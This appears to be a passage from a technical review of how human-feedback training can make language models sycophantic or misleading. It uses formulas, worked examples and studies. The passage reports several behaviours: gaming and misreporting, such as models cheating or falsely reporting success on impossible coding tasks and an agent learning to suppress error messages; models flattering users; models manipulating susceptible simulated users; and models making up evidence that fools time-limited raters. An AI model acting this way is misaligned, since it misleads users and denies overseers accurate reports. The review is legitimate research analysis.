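where P is the probability that raters pick the agreeing answer, and the average runs over answers that the starting policy would give. With unlimited data and choices that fit the Bradley-Terry formula, these log-odds equal the difference between the two answers' scores, so B equals the mean reward gap. In the 60% example, both are 0.41.

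Because B averages log-odds instead of counting wins, raters can choose agreement most of the time and still produce a reward model that favours correction on average. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is crude flattery that wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs but B is −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100%. In this example, though, training reduces sycophancy only when η is below about 0.1. Above that, the flattery's share has little further to fall, because it began as just a tenth of agreeing answers, while the other nine tenths keep becoming more common.

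Raters' choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula at all. Shapira and colleagues then prove a weaker result:

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ × (1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and the average error is two percentage points, the correction is 0.22, so a B of 0.41 guarantees that the reward favours agreement. With an error of four points, the correction is 0.44, which exceeds B, so the guarantee no longer holds. In one of the paper's examples, with four possible answers and inconsistent preferences between them, B is positive (0.32) but the mean reward gap is negative (−0.07).

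B measures a bias towards agreeing with the user, whichever side of the topic the user takes. Raters could favour answers that agree with a user who overstates a risk and also answers that agree with a user who denies it. A developer who balanced the two sides of every dispute in the training data would still get a reward model that favours agreement.

### Evidence from reward models

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N answers and the reward model's favourite goes to the user. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in sycophancy is then

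N × Cov(A, U^(N − 1))

where U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. The formula has the same form as the one for training, but it depends only on how answers rank. In the simple example, agreeing answers always outrank correcting ones, so a correction reaches the user only if all N answers are corrections. With a starting rate of 30% and N = 5, the user gets an agreeing answer 83% of the time. This would be equally true if raters chose agreement 51% of the time instead of 60%. Real scores also reflect many other qualities, so that the two groups overlap and a tiny bias has a smaller effect.

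Sharma and colleagues used the reward model for Claude 2 in best-of-N selection, picking from up to 32 answers by a version of Claude 1.3. Picking from more answers reduced two forms of sycophancy: adopting the user's suggested answer, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Both fell further with a modified reward model, which scored each answer as if the user had asked for the truth and the assistant had promised it. During its reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes and gave biased feedback on their arguments more often. Another Anthropic model gave biased feedback and adopted suggested answers more often as it trained, but showed no clear trend in repeating mistakes.

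These results fit a theory in which the direction of change depends on the prompts, the starting policy and the strength of optimisation, but so would almost any other pattern. Testing the theory requires measuring the scores first and using them to predict the direction, which Shapira and colleagues did next.

One study used questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the chatbot's. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers meant to support the user had the higher average score. This share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

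The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to a different language model. As N grew, its answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. The sign of the gap, which had been measured on other answers, therefore predicted the direction of change. The researchers also found that this model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. That comparison pooled all the prompts, so it did not test whether sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second.

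The measurement has weaknesses. The two instructions may have changed more than agreement, since supportive answers could be warmer or more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or intensity of sentiment. The test set also includes questions on which agreement is harmless, such as one in which the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue. The researchers did not have the raters' choices on these prompts, so they showed that a gap in the reward predicts behaviour, but not that raters' liking for agreement created the gap. The gap could also arise because the reward model fails to identify the right answer and scores a correction too low.

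### Penalising agreement

If the reward model overvalues agreement, a developer can subtract the excess:

corrected score = score − λ × A

applied only to prompts where the user's view is false. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy. They prove that the answer is

λ = (1/η) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that is negative. Among all policies that agree with false views no more often than the starting policy, this penalty produces the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would have reached. In the 60% example m₁/m₀ is 1.5 to the power η, so λ is 0.41 at every strength of optimisation, and the trained policy agrees 30% of the time, as it did at the start. The penalty does nothing about those 30%.

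Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that keeps the average rate of sycophancy from rising. Sycophancy can still increase on some prompts if it decreases on others. They did not train a model with either penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

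In practice, A has to come from a detector, such as another language model that judges whether an answer endorses the user's view. Agreement can be hard to detect because users often imply their views, and an answer can endorse a view softly or by omission. Suppose a detector misses a fifth of agreeing answers, and the missed ones score as well as the rest. With λ = 0.41 and η = 5, the policy in the example ends up agreeing 50% of the time instead of 30%, and the detector misses about two thirds of its agreeing answers. A developer who monitored training with the same detector would see measured sycophancy fall from 24% to 17%.

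The penalty also requires knowing which of the user's views are false. A developer can check this for questions of general knowledge, but often nobody can check it for a user's business plan or account of a quarrel. Applying the penalty to every prompt would avoid this problem but teach the policy to contradict users who are right.

### Feedback from the users themselves

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeing answer can seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who does not share the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. They conjecture, but have not tested, that if shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Chatbots' thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect such judgements, because users rate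 answers that endorsed or corrected their own views.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, and none of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

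A change in weighting could have this effect even if the bias in users' ratings stays the same. As a made-up example, suppose that the main reward favours correction by 0.3 and users' ratings favour agreement by 0.4. If users' ratings have a weight of 30%, the combined reward favours correction by 0.09. At 60%, it favours agreement by 0.12. With η = 5 and a starting agreement rate of 30%, the first mixture lowers agreement to 21% and the second raises it to 44%.

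OpenAI's account is the best public evidence of this mechanism in a widely used product, but it is a company's diagnosis of its own failure. How much the users' ratings contributed is unknown, because OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to the reward signals or a comparison with a model trained without those ratings. It also listed other changes that may have contributed, and said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

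In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The settings included therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on personal decisions and political questions. The trained models reliably learned to get good ratings through manipulation or deception. In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them, while behaving acceptably with everyone else.

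Shapira and colleagues' formula suggests why such a small minority can matter. It applies to each prompt separately, and a conversation with a susceptible user is a different prompt from one with anyone else. Suppose that a manipulative answer scores 1 higher than an honest one with susceptible users and 1 lower with others, and that the starting policy manipulates 1% of the time. At η = 5, the rate rises to 60% with susceptible users and falls almost to zero with the rest. If 2% of users are susceptible, the overall rate is 1.2%, barely above the original 1%. On average, users strongly prefer honest answers, and a developer who examined a random sample of conversations would find little wrong.

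Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by mixing safety data into the training and using another language model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the models sometimes learned subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that a model can learn to identify and exploit a small group of susceptible users when their messages reveal their susceptibility. It cannot show how common or recognisable such people are among a real chatbot's users, because the researchers designed the simulated users and decided which ones were susceptible.

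### Raters' moods and working conditions

A shared bias need not have anything to do with agreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful or distressing work could shift what raters reward. A strained rater might, for instance, come to favour answers that offer immediate and intense emotional support. The reward model would then learn from an average over raters' states:

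observed preference = average over states s of P(rater picks A over B in state s)

Suppose rested raters choose an intensely comforting answer over a measured one 50% of the time, and exhausted raters choose it 70% of the time. If exhausted raters supply half the comparisons, the comforting answer wins 60% of them. A reward model fitted to this data scores the comforting answer 0.41 higher, the same advantage that agreement had in the earlier example, and optimisation enlarges it in the same way.

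Raters' moods would add only random error if they varied independently and pushed choices in different directions. A persistent shift in one direction is a systematic error, even if it affects each rater independently. Shared working conditions could also make raters' errors correlated, and 1,000 judgements with a correlation of 0.01 between every pair are only as precise as about 91 independent ones. The usual quality check, which measures agreement between raters, would not catch the bias because raters who are exhausted in the same way may agree very well.

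Nobody has yet shown that this happens. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate or label harmful content rather than from people who compare chatbot answers. Some workers may do both jobs, so strain from one could carry over to the other. Checking this would require records of what each rater had seen and how long they had worked, which public datasets usually lack.

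### How much sycophancy comes from preference training

If raters' bias were the main cause of sycophancy, the behaviour should appear or grow sharply during preference training. Several research groups tested this in 2026 on open models whose developers had published versions from different stages of training. The earliest version is the base model, which has been trained only to predict text, before any supervised fine-tuning (on example answers) or preference training.

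*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. It separates two quantities that earlier tests had mixed together. A model's lead is the difference in log-probability between its own answer and the one the user suggests. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model changes its answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A model with a lead of 1 switches under a push of 2, but a model with a lead of 4 keeps its answer under a push of 3, even though the suggestion influenced it more.

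Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of two to twenty. A trained model can therefore change its answer less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight. This would appear as an improvement on a test that counts changed answers.

Yao and colleagues found that every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and that a professor's claim moved the models further than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Giving way in conversation mostly arose later in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least confident in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning,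 and preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in OLMo 2. Most of the models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, so the results may not apply to large models that reason before they answer.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several measures of sycophancy in SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Supervised fine-tuning generally caused the largest increase, and preference training caused a modest increase or none. On one measure, preference training lowered the sycophancy rate for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 and raised it by 3.3 percentage points for OLMo 3. On another, OLMo 3's rate rose by 8.0 points in supervised fine-tuning, 2.2 in DPO and 11.7 in a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Comparisons with the base models are less reliable because some of those models' responses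 were malformed.

Other studies of OLMo 3 have produced conflicting results. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and then stayed level. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports an important change earlier still, during mid-training, a late phase of building the base model. In the 7-billion-parameter version, an index of giving way to a stated opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of that phase. Differences between the tests probably explain part of the disagreement. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and found that researchers had not checked them against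 what people perceive as sycophantic.

Even the increase that Blank and colleagues found is not evidence of rater bias. Most of OLMo 3's DPO data paired a strong language model's answer, which was automatically labeled as preferred, with a weak model's answer, so no rater chose between them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a search of this data for signs of sycophancy, using a language model as judge and detectors built from OLMo 3's internal activity. The search found very little, and removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced the trained model's sycophancy only slightly.

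Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on 15 models they trained by DPO on answers from different pairs of language models. The more sycophantic the preferred model was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the trained model became. DPO apparently moves a policy towards the preferred model's general tendencies, including those that the training examples barely show. Shapira and colleagues' account does not cover this effect, because it treats each prompt separately and assumes the reward model can assign any score to any answer. Under those assumptions, comparisons on one subject cannot change behaviour on another.

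These findings do not contradict the amplification mechanism, which applies whenever a reward favours agreement, regardless of why. But they weaken the inference that a sycophantic chatbot must have had biased raters, because it may have learned sycophancy from its pretraining text, from example answers, or from another model. To separate these causes, an experiment would need to train the same starting policy on two sets of human comparisons that differ only in how strongly the raters favour agreement, and none of these studies did this.

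## When raters see the work but cannot judge it

The raters who mistook hovering for grasping could not see enough through the camera to tell the difference. Other raters see the whole output but cannot check most of it, for example because they have three minutes to judge an answer about a long article or cannot follow the algorithm in a program. They rely instead on signs that usually accompany good work, such as a confident tone, length, tidy formatting or success on a few simple tests. The reward model learns to give higher scores for those signs, and training makes them more common whether or not the work improves.

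Often the work improves too, because raters do catch some errors. Suppose that raters approve 90% of correct answers, 10% of answers with an obvious error and 80% of answers with a subtle error, and that the reward model's score equals this approval rate. With η = 5, the formula for the optimised policy gives these results for an easy task and a hard one:

| | Easy task, before training | After | Hard task, before training | After |
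|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| Obvious error | 30% | 1% | 75% | 7% |
| Subtle error | 10% | 9% | 20% | 66% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters approve | 28% | 74% | 25% | 73% |
| Wrong and approved, as a share of all answers | 11% | 7% | 24% | 53% |

On both tasks, training nearly triples the share of wrong answers that raters accept, because it removes most of the errors they notice. This does little harm on the easy task, since few wrong answers remain. On the hard task, the starting policy rarely finds the correct answer, so subtle errors replace most of the obvious ones. Judging whether training has made things worse therefore requires knowing how many answers are wrong as well as what share of them raters accept.

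### What raters rely on instead of checking

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied which errors affect raters' scores and which errors raters notice. They asked one group of crowd-workers to score 900 texts for quality by whatever standards seemed important, and another group to mark the same texts for ten types of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models of the time. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's quality score the most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the source material did.

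In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and either simply or in technical language. They also checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. Raters missed many factual errors and misrepresentations, especially in assertive texts compared with cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. But raters marked more factual errors in the cautious texts than in the ordinary ones. A reward built from these marks would favour the ordinary texts for accuracy, even though they contained more factual errors.

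Raters' scores for quality and assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68. This does not establish that assertiveness raises quality scores, because raters may perceive a good answer as more assertive. Hosking and colleagues had only preliminary evidence that training enlarges the effect. At a given level of quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model that had not had the same kind of reinforcement learning, but the two models also differed in other ways.

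Later studies with newer models found similar habits. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people judging chatbot answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether readers could spot flaws in a model's written reasoning, and missing steps were the hardest to notice. Language models given the same task had the same weakness, detecting 30–68% of omissions but 70–94% of contradictions. Omissions are harder to notice because the reader has to know what should have been there, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. Training on such readers' judgements would remove contradictions more reliably than omissions.

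### An experiment with time-limited raters

The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It tested whether ordinary training, with no deliberate instruction or incentive to deceive, makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people.

In one task, reading comprehension, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task was competitive programming. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. On each task, raters judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions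 before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version they were judging. They earned more when they judged correctly.

The models were small, at about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model once with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar answers, and once with a general reward model fitted to choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model for the programming task, so they wrote a rule to imitate raters. In a pilot study, raters had run 2.4 simple tests on each program on average, so the rule rewarded a program for passing the two easiest of the benchmark's tests for that problem (out of 34 on average). The rule's scores correlated with raters' judgements at 0.59, almost as closely as raters' judgements correlated with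 each other (0.63).

Training hardly improved correctness in any of the three set-ups, but raters approved more of the answers and misjudged more of them:

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
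| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise did not come from a change in which questions it got wrong. The reading task was very hard for raters even at the start. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so 42.9% was only slightly better than chance and 58.5% was worse.

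If correctness stayed the same, almost all the extra errors in programming were wrong programs that raters accepted, because approval and error rose by the same amount. With the task-specific reward model, error rose by 15.6 points but approval by only 6.0. On the same assumption, nearly a third of the extra errors there were right answers that raters rejected, and the rest were wrong answers that they accepted.

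Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the raters' comments to find out why. On the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the starting model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched sides halfway. The trained model's arguments consistently supported one answer and included plausible quotations and statistics. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests. One rater was certain that a program was correct after it passed all four of the rater's tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. If the rater's tests had been a random sample of the benchmark's, the program would have passed all four about once in 200 tries. Raters tended to write simple tests, and training had rewarded programs for passing such tests.

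Lack of effort doesn't explain the raters' errors. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained. The increase was statistically significant in all three set-ups, but only just for programming (p = 0.049).

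Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for true correctness. Correctness then improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. The researchers concluded that the models had learned to exploit raters' weaknesses because the rewards were flawed, not because of reinforcement learning as such. The comparison is not quite fair on the reading task, because the correctness reward ignored the model's arguments and so did not train it to make them persuasive. Raters often answered that they were unsure.

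### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on this work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that running the original code on the reading task with the general reward model reproduced the published pattern, in which reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already chose B 88.5% of the time.

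The cause appeared to be missing text. The training code cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the cut stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, without any of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Training therefore encouraged the policy to be persuasive while giving it little chance to learn to be right.

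They found a milder version of the problem in the programming task. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit alone could encourage dense code, which people find harder to read.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected and reran one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, and replaced Llama 2, which could not take in such long texts, with the newer Llama 3.1. They also made the model give its reasons before its answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to tell it to distrust any quotation that did not match the story. Accuracy rose to about 70% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

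To isolate the effect of the missing text, they cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it did not fall as the reward rose, so the result did not meet the reviewers' definition of reward hacking.

This last run weakens the review's claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. Removing the information again did not bring the hacking back, so the change of model or instructions must also have mattered. Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate those two changes, and say either explanation would make the original result fragile. Their definition of hacking is also narrower than Wen and colleagues' original concern that reward would improve while correctness did not. That concern still applies to a model whose reward rises while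 its accuracy stays near 50%.

Chandna and colleagues first published their review on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. The forum version includes a reply from authors of the original study, who defend the flaws in the reward as a deliberate part of the design. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a system built to exhibit a failure so that researchers can study it. According to the reply:

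- They never instructed the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. Deceiving people was therefore an unintended result, even though the flaws in the reward were intended.
- They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text, as earlier research on AI debate had done.
- Popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

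The reviewers answer that the judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. They also object that the original paper presented its process as standard RLHF and never mentioned these choices. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs, but a reader would have to notice that the passage is not among them.

The reply makes a fair case for studying very poor supervision, and people do sometimes judge answers about texts they haven't read. But even the hurried raters in the experiment had the story in front of them, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. The reply also narrows the original claim. If the flaws were deliberate, the experiment tests what happens when supervision is this poor, and it can't establish how often ordinary training produces the same result.

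### What evidence remains

The human part of the reading experiment is still informative. The model learned to argue with a judge that could not check anything, and its arguments then also worked on people who had three minutes to check. This was not guaranteed, since many tricks that exploit a reward model look absurd to a person. But the size of the effect may depend heavily on the missing text, and Chandna and colleagues think the effect was probably much inflated.

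Their rerun does not show that the effect vanishes when the text is restored, because they did not repeat the study with human raters. The corrected model still answered nearly three in ten questions wrongly, and nobody has measured whether those wrong answers were more convincing than before training, as wrong answers were on the easy task in the table at the start of this section.

The programming result holds up better. In the forum version, the reviewers write that they would be somewhat surprised if the faults they found explained most of the effect on that task, though they call for more analysis. The comparison run supports this view, because raters became more confident and better calibrated when the reward required programs to pass every test. That run probably used the same length limits, and if so, the limits alone cannot explain why the other programs fooled people. Still, the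 evidence comes from ten students judging one small model's programs, and the model's reward was a rule based on two tests. A developer who rewarded programs for passing more tests would expect a smaller effect.

Both sides accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues also accept that this has happened in real products trained on user ratings, but they question how strong the incentive is when developers train on judgements from hired raters, with a sound process and enough information.

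### Whether checking is easier than producing

An optimistic reply to these concerns is that raters only have to recognise good work, which is often much easier than doing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is an answer. A rater can also recognise a simulated robot's backflip without being able to program one. On this view, raters only need to be right more often than not.

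*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about AI in university mathematics, accepts this reply only where there is an easy check with a definite end. Judging whether an exponential or a logistic curve better describes growth, or whether a plausible proof step is valid, takes roughly as much skill as doing the work. It can take more, because a plausible error is harder to catch in someone else's work than to avoid in one's own.

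Even where quick checks exist, they are usually better for rejecting work than for approving it, because one failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a wrong program can still pass a few tests. Three tests with randomly chosen inputs have a 78% chance of exposing a program that fails on 40% of inputs, but only a 14% chance of exposing one that fails on 5%. Raising that 14% to 95% would take 59 tests. These figures are optimistic, because a policy trained on the results of simple tests will come to write programs that fail mainly on inputs such tests do not include.

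Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, draw related distinctions. They call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if the criteria are unclear. Some fuzzy tasks are nevertheless easy to supervise. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to say precisely how. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Taken together with the evidence on tests, this suggests four cases:

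| Kind of task | Examples | What a rater can learn from a quick check |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap and complete check exists | Factorising a number; a proof written so that software can verify it | Whether the output is right |
| A cheap but partial check exists | A program with a few tests | That the program fails somewhere, but not that it always works |
| Quality is hard to define but easy to see | A backflip; finding a bus in a picture | Whether the output is good |
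| No short check exists | Choosing a mathematical model; judging what an experiment implies | Little, without most of the skill needed to do the work |

The optimistic reply holds for factorising and backflips. It holds for programs to the extent that the tests cover the ways a program can fail, and it mostly fails for judgements about which model to use or what a result implies.

Mathematical proof is a borderline case. Bowkis and colleagues class proving a result as a crisp task, while *Ascertaining Learning* treats checking a proof as work for someone with full competence. These views are compatible because experts with enough time will usually agree on whether a proof is valid, but a rater who has only ten minutes or lacks the training cannot judge it. A task can therefore have a definite right answer and still produce unreliable feedback, because training depends on how well the actual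 raters can check the work in the time they have.

### Whether better systems are harder to judge

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect the gap between looking right and being right to widen as AI agents that do research on AI safety grow more capable. These agents will produce more elaborate work and may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow. They may also make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers won't know to look for. For example, an agent might put the name of a secret test in a file that the tested model can read, which few human researchers would do. Because training rewards the agents for approval, the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

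Parts of this argument are easier to assess with a simple formula. Let w be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, and m the share of wrong outputs that raters miss:

share of outputs that are wrong but accepted = w × m

If 40% of outputs are wrong and raters miss a quarter of those errors, then 10% of all outputs are wrong but accepted. If a better system is wrong only 8% of the time, raters will accept fewer wrong outputs than before even if they miss every error. So on a fixed set of tasks, the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted must eventually fall to zero if the system keeps getting more accurate, however subtle its remaining errors are.

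The gap keeps widening only if people keep giving better systems harder work, so that w stays high while m rises. Bowkis and colleagues assume people will, because in the plans they criticise, agents take over more difficult research as they improve. They cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These tests measured how models behave when they cannot succeed, not whether people were fooled. Bowkis and colleagues say that many errors of this sort are still fairly easy to catch.

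The consequences of a mistake also depend on whether anyone finds it later. In most fields, further research or practical use exposes errors that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on very capable AI cannot rely on this, because a wrong verdict could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

Harm can increase with the volume of work even if accuracy improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the rate of mistakes, harmful approvals rise by half. The paper also cites evidence that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. By that account, m can rise just because w has fallen, even if the errors are no subtler.

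Recent measurements of expert judgement are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. *GDPval* (2025) compares models' work on professional tasks with work by human professionals. Its expert graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and they agreed most about the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. But agreement doesn't measure accuracy, since experts comparing two equally good pieces of work will often disagree without either being wrong.

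*EduPanel* (2026) measured accuracy more directly by planting errors in the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos and asking experts to check it. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct outputs. They seldom acted on what they noticed, revising their own ratings in 21% of cases when the output contained a planted error and in 17% when it was correct. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and the study cannot show a trend because the experts judged only one system.

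If experts kept objecting to 44% of errors and 10% of correct outputs, a larger share of their objections would be mistaken when errors were rarer. About two thirds would be mistaken if one output in ten were wrong, and 96% if one in a hundred were. A reward model could still learn from these objections that errors are bad, because raters would object to errors more than four times as often as to correct work. But it would need a lot of data, and the errors would need to have something recognisable in common.

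## What is learned when raters see only part of what happened

More time or training can in principle correct some rater errors, but neither helps a rater judge a step they never saw. When an AI agent installs software, searches the web or edits files, its raters may see only a log or a closing summary. Lang and colleagues worked out what preference-based training produces when raters have this limited view. They assumed every other condition was ideal, so any failure they derive comes from what the rater cannot see.

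### From an observation to an apparent return

An observation is the part of a trajectory that the rater sees. Different trajectories can produce the same observation. For example, a log that never mentions a program fits a trajectory in which the system did not try to install it, and also one in which the installation failed and the system suppressed the error message. The rater's belief, B, gives a probability to each trajectory that could lie behind the observation. The trajectory's apparent return is the average return over those possibilities:

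G_obs = sum over possible trajectories of (probability under B × G)

If the rater thinks a trajectory worth 1 and a trajectory worth −5 are equally likely, the apparent return is −2, whichever one happened.

Raters can only choose by what they believe happened, so the apparent return, G_obs, replaces the true return, G, in the Boltzmann formula. Standard training assumes that raters saw everything and chose by G. It recovers exact differences in G_obs from their choices but treats them as differences in G. The reward model's scores converge on G_obs plus a constant, and reinforcement learning then maximises the average G_obs. As with the hovering robot hand, nothing in the data reveals the mistake. Lang and colleagues note that DPO has the same problem.

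The derivation assumes deterministic observations: a given trajectory always looks the same to the rater, though different trajectories can look alike. If what raters see varied by chance, the result would change. Suppose a trajectory appears to be worth 4 half the time and 0 the other half, because lines are sometimes missing from the log, and raters compare it with an option worth 0. At β = 1, they pick it 98% of the time when it appears to be worth 4 and 50% of the time when it appears to be worth 0, or 74% overall. Training would produce an estimated gap of 1.05, although the average apparent gap is 2.

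### A hidden error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, a system installs the drivers for a graphics card and may then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The rater sees only the log. After installing the drivers, the system can stop, try to install CUDA with ordinary logging, or try to install it with a command that suppresses error messages. With that command, the log still shows a successful installation but shows nothing if the installation fails.

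Call the rater's suspicion the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. At 50% suspicion, the returns are:

| What happened after the drivers | Log entry about CUDA | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed, error logged | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | None | −5 | −2 |
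| System stopped | None | 1 | −2 |

A hidden failure is worth 1 less than a visible one because the rater would object to the hiding if they knew about it. Lang and colleagues call this penalty r, so here r = 1.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. The true and apparent values of ordinary logging are then both 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. Hiding errors has a true value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, but an apparent value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Stopping has a true value of 1 and an apparent value of −2. Ordinary logging is the best plan, but training favours hiding errors because that plan has the highest apparent value.

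A starting policy that rarely hides errors offers limited protection. If it hides errors 1% of the time and uses ordinary logging otherwise, optimisation multiplies the odds of hiding by exp(η), because the apparent advantage of hiding is 1. The optimised policy hides errors 60% of the time at η = 5 and more than 99% of the time at η = 10.

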